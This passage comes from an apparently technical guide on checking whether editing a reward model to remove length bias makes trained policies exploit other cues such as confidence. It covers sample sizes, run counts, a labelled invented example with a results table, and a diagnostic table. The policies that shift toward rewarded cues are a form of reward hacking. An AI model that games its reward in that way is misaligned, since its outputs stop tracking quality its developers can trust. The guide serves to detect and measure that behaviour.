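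Testing more cues also makes false alarms more likely. If the errors are independent, testing five unaffected cues at the 95% level gives a 23% chance of finding drift in at least one. Lamparth and colleagues accept such false alarms because they would rather not miss a substitution. A tester can check an unexpected drift on new prompts.

The tolerance determines how many prompts are needed. Suppose the difference in a cue between the two policies' responses to a prompt has a standard deviation of 1. With 512 prompts, as in the best-of-64 test on AlpacaEval, the interval extends 0.09 on either side of the estimate, so it fits inside a band of ±0.1 only if the estimate is within about 0.01 of zero. With about 1,500 prompts, the interval extends 0.05 on either side and still fits if the estimate is up to 0.05 from zero.

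Comparing accuracy takes more data. If exactly one of the two reward models chooses correctly on 10% of problems, the 807 problems in the GSM8K test give an interval of ±2.2 points for the difference in accuracy. Narrowing it to ±1 point takes about 3,800 problems.

The number of runs usually limits tests that involve policy training. Judging from the intervals in the length-penalty experiment, TriviaQA accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 3 points without a penalty, 5 points with the moderate penalty and 12 points with the strong one. To estimate the effect on accuracy to within 5 points, a tester would need about five runs per reward for the moderate penalty and about 22 per reward, or 44 in total, for the strong one. These are minimums, because four runs give only a rough estimate of the variation. Few developers will train 44 policies, so they should either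 accept a wider band or treat large variation between runs as a reason not to use the correction.

If quality falls at every strength of the correction, the cue did not necessarily carry useful information. Length is spurious by definition, but with starting policy D, quality still falls in proportion to the strength of the correction because this policy's longer answers happen to be better.

### An invented example

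Heron is a hypothetical reward model with invented results. Its developer projects length out of the reward head. Before the edit, Heron picked the correct answer in 82% of controlled pairs where that answer was longer and 71% where it was shorter. After the edit, the figures are 78% and 77%, and accuracy on pairs of matched length is still 78%. A probe for length has an AUC of 0.98 both before and after, because editing the head doesn't change the activations the probe is applied to.

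The developer plans to use the reward with two starting policies, Wren and Finch. Wren's longer answers tend to be better but contain more hedging. Finch's longer answers tend to be slightly worse and are no more or less confident than its shorter ones. The tolerance is 1 point for accuracy and 0.1 standard deviations for each cue. The table shows how the policies trained on the edited reward differ from those trained on the original, with 95% intervals.

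| Measure | Wren | Finch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (points) | −2.9 (−4.3 to −1.5) | +2.6 (1.3 to 3.9) |
| Length | −0.48 (−0.55 to −0.41) | −0.45 (−0.52 to −0.38) |
| Confidence | +0.23 (0.16 to 0.30) | +0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09) |
| Sycophancy | +0.01 (−0.06 to 0.08) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.07) |
| Formatting | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05) | −0.05 (−0.12 to 0.02) |

For Wren, the outcome is harmful bias substitution, because accuracy fell and confidence rose by more than the tolerance. The developer then compares confident and plain answers of equal length and finds that Heron rewards confidence as much as before. Confidence therefore rose because Wren tends to hedge in long answers and now writes fewer of them. With half the correction, accuracy is still 1.5 points lower than with the original reward, and weaker corrections don't improve on the original either. The edit is a bad choice for Wren, and rewarding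 confidence less would probably not recover the accuracy.

For Finch, accuracy rose, but the interval for formatting extends just outside the tolerance band, so the outcome is undecided. The developer evaluates more prompts and narrows the interval to between −0.08 and 0. Finch also does better than it did before any training. The developer can now report successful removal for Finch, but only with respect to confidence, sycophancy and formatting. A general claim that Heron's length bias is gone would be misleading, because the same edit made Wren worse.

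### When the tests disagree

If an audit test and a policy test conflict, the policy test better predicts how the reward will affect the tested policy. The audit tests and probes help explain the result and show what might change if someone refits the reward head or trains a different policy.

| Results | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A probe recovers the cue, but the policy does not exploit it | The current reward head does not use the information | Accept it if the head will stay fixed; otherwise refit the head and test again |
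| Probes for the removed cue are at chance, but another cue drifts during training | The reward gives credit for the other cue, or the two cues were correlated in the policy's responses | Compare responses that differ only in the other cue, and measure the correlation |
| Controlled pairs pass, but best-of-N picks longer answers than a random choice would | Longer candidates are better, or the candidates differ in length in a way that the pairs did not cover | Compare candidates of equal quality within each prompt |
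| Best-of-N shows no drift, but training does | Training has amplified responses that the starting policy rarely wrote | Read responses from late in training and look for the habit in earlier ones |
| Quality rises and another cue falls in a welcome direction | Formally success with drift, but harmless | Report the change and accept the correction |
| Quality falls and no listed cue changes | The correction removed useful information, or the policy exploits an unlisted cue | Try weaker corrections and search for unnamed cues |
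| Every cue changes less during training than it did with the original reward | The edit may have shrunk the scale of the reward | Rescale the scores, or compare policies at the same KL divergence |
| Two starting policies give different outcomes | Cues and quality are correlated differently in their responses | Report each outcome separately and test any new policy before use |
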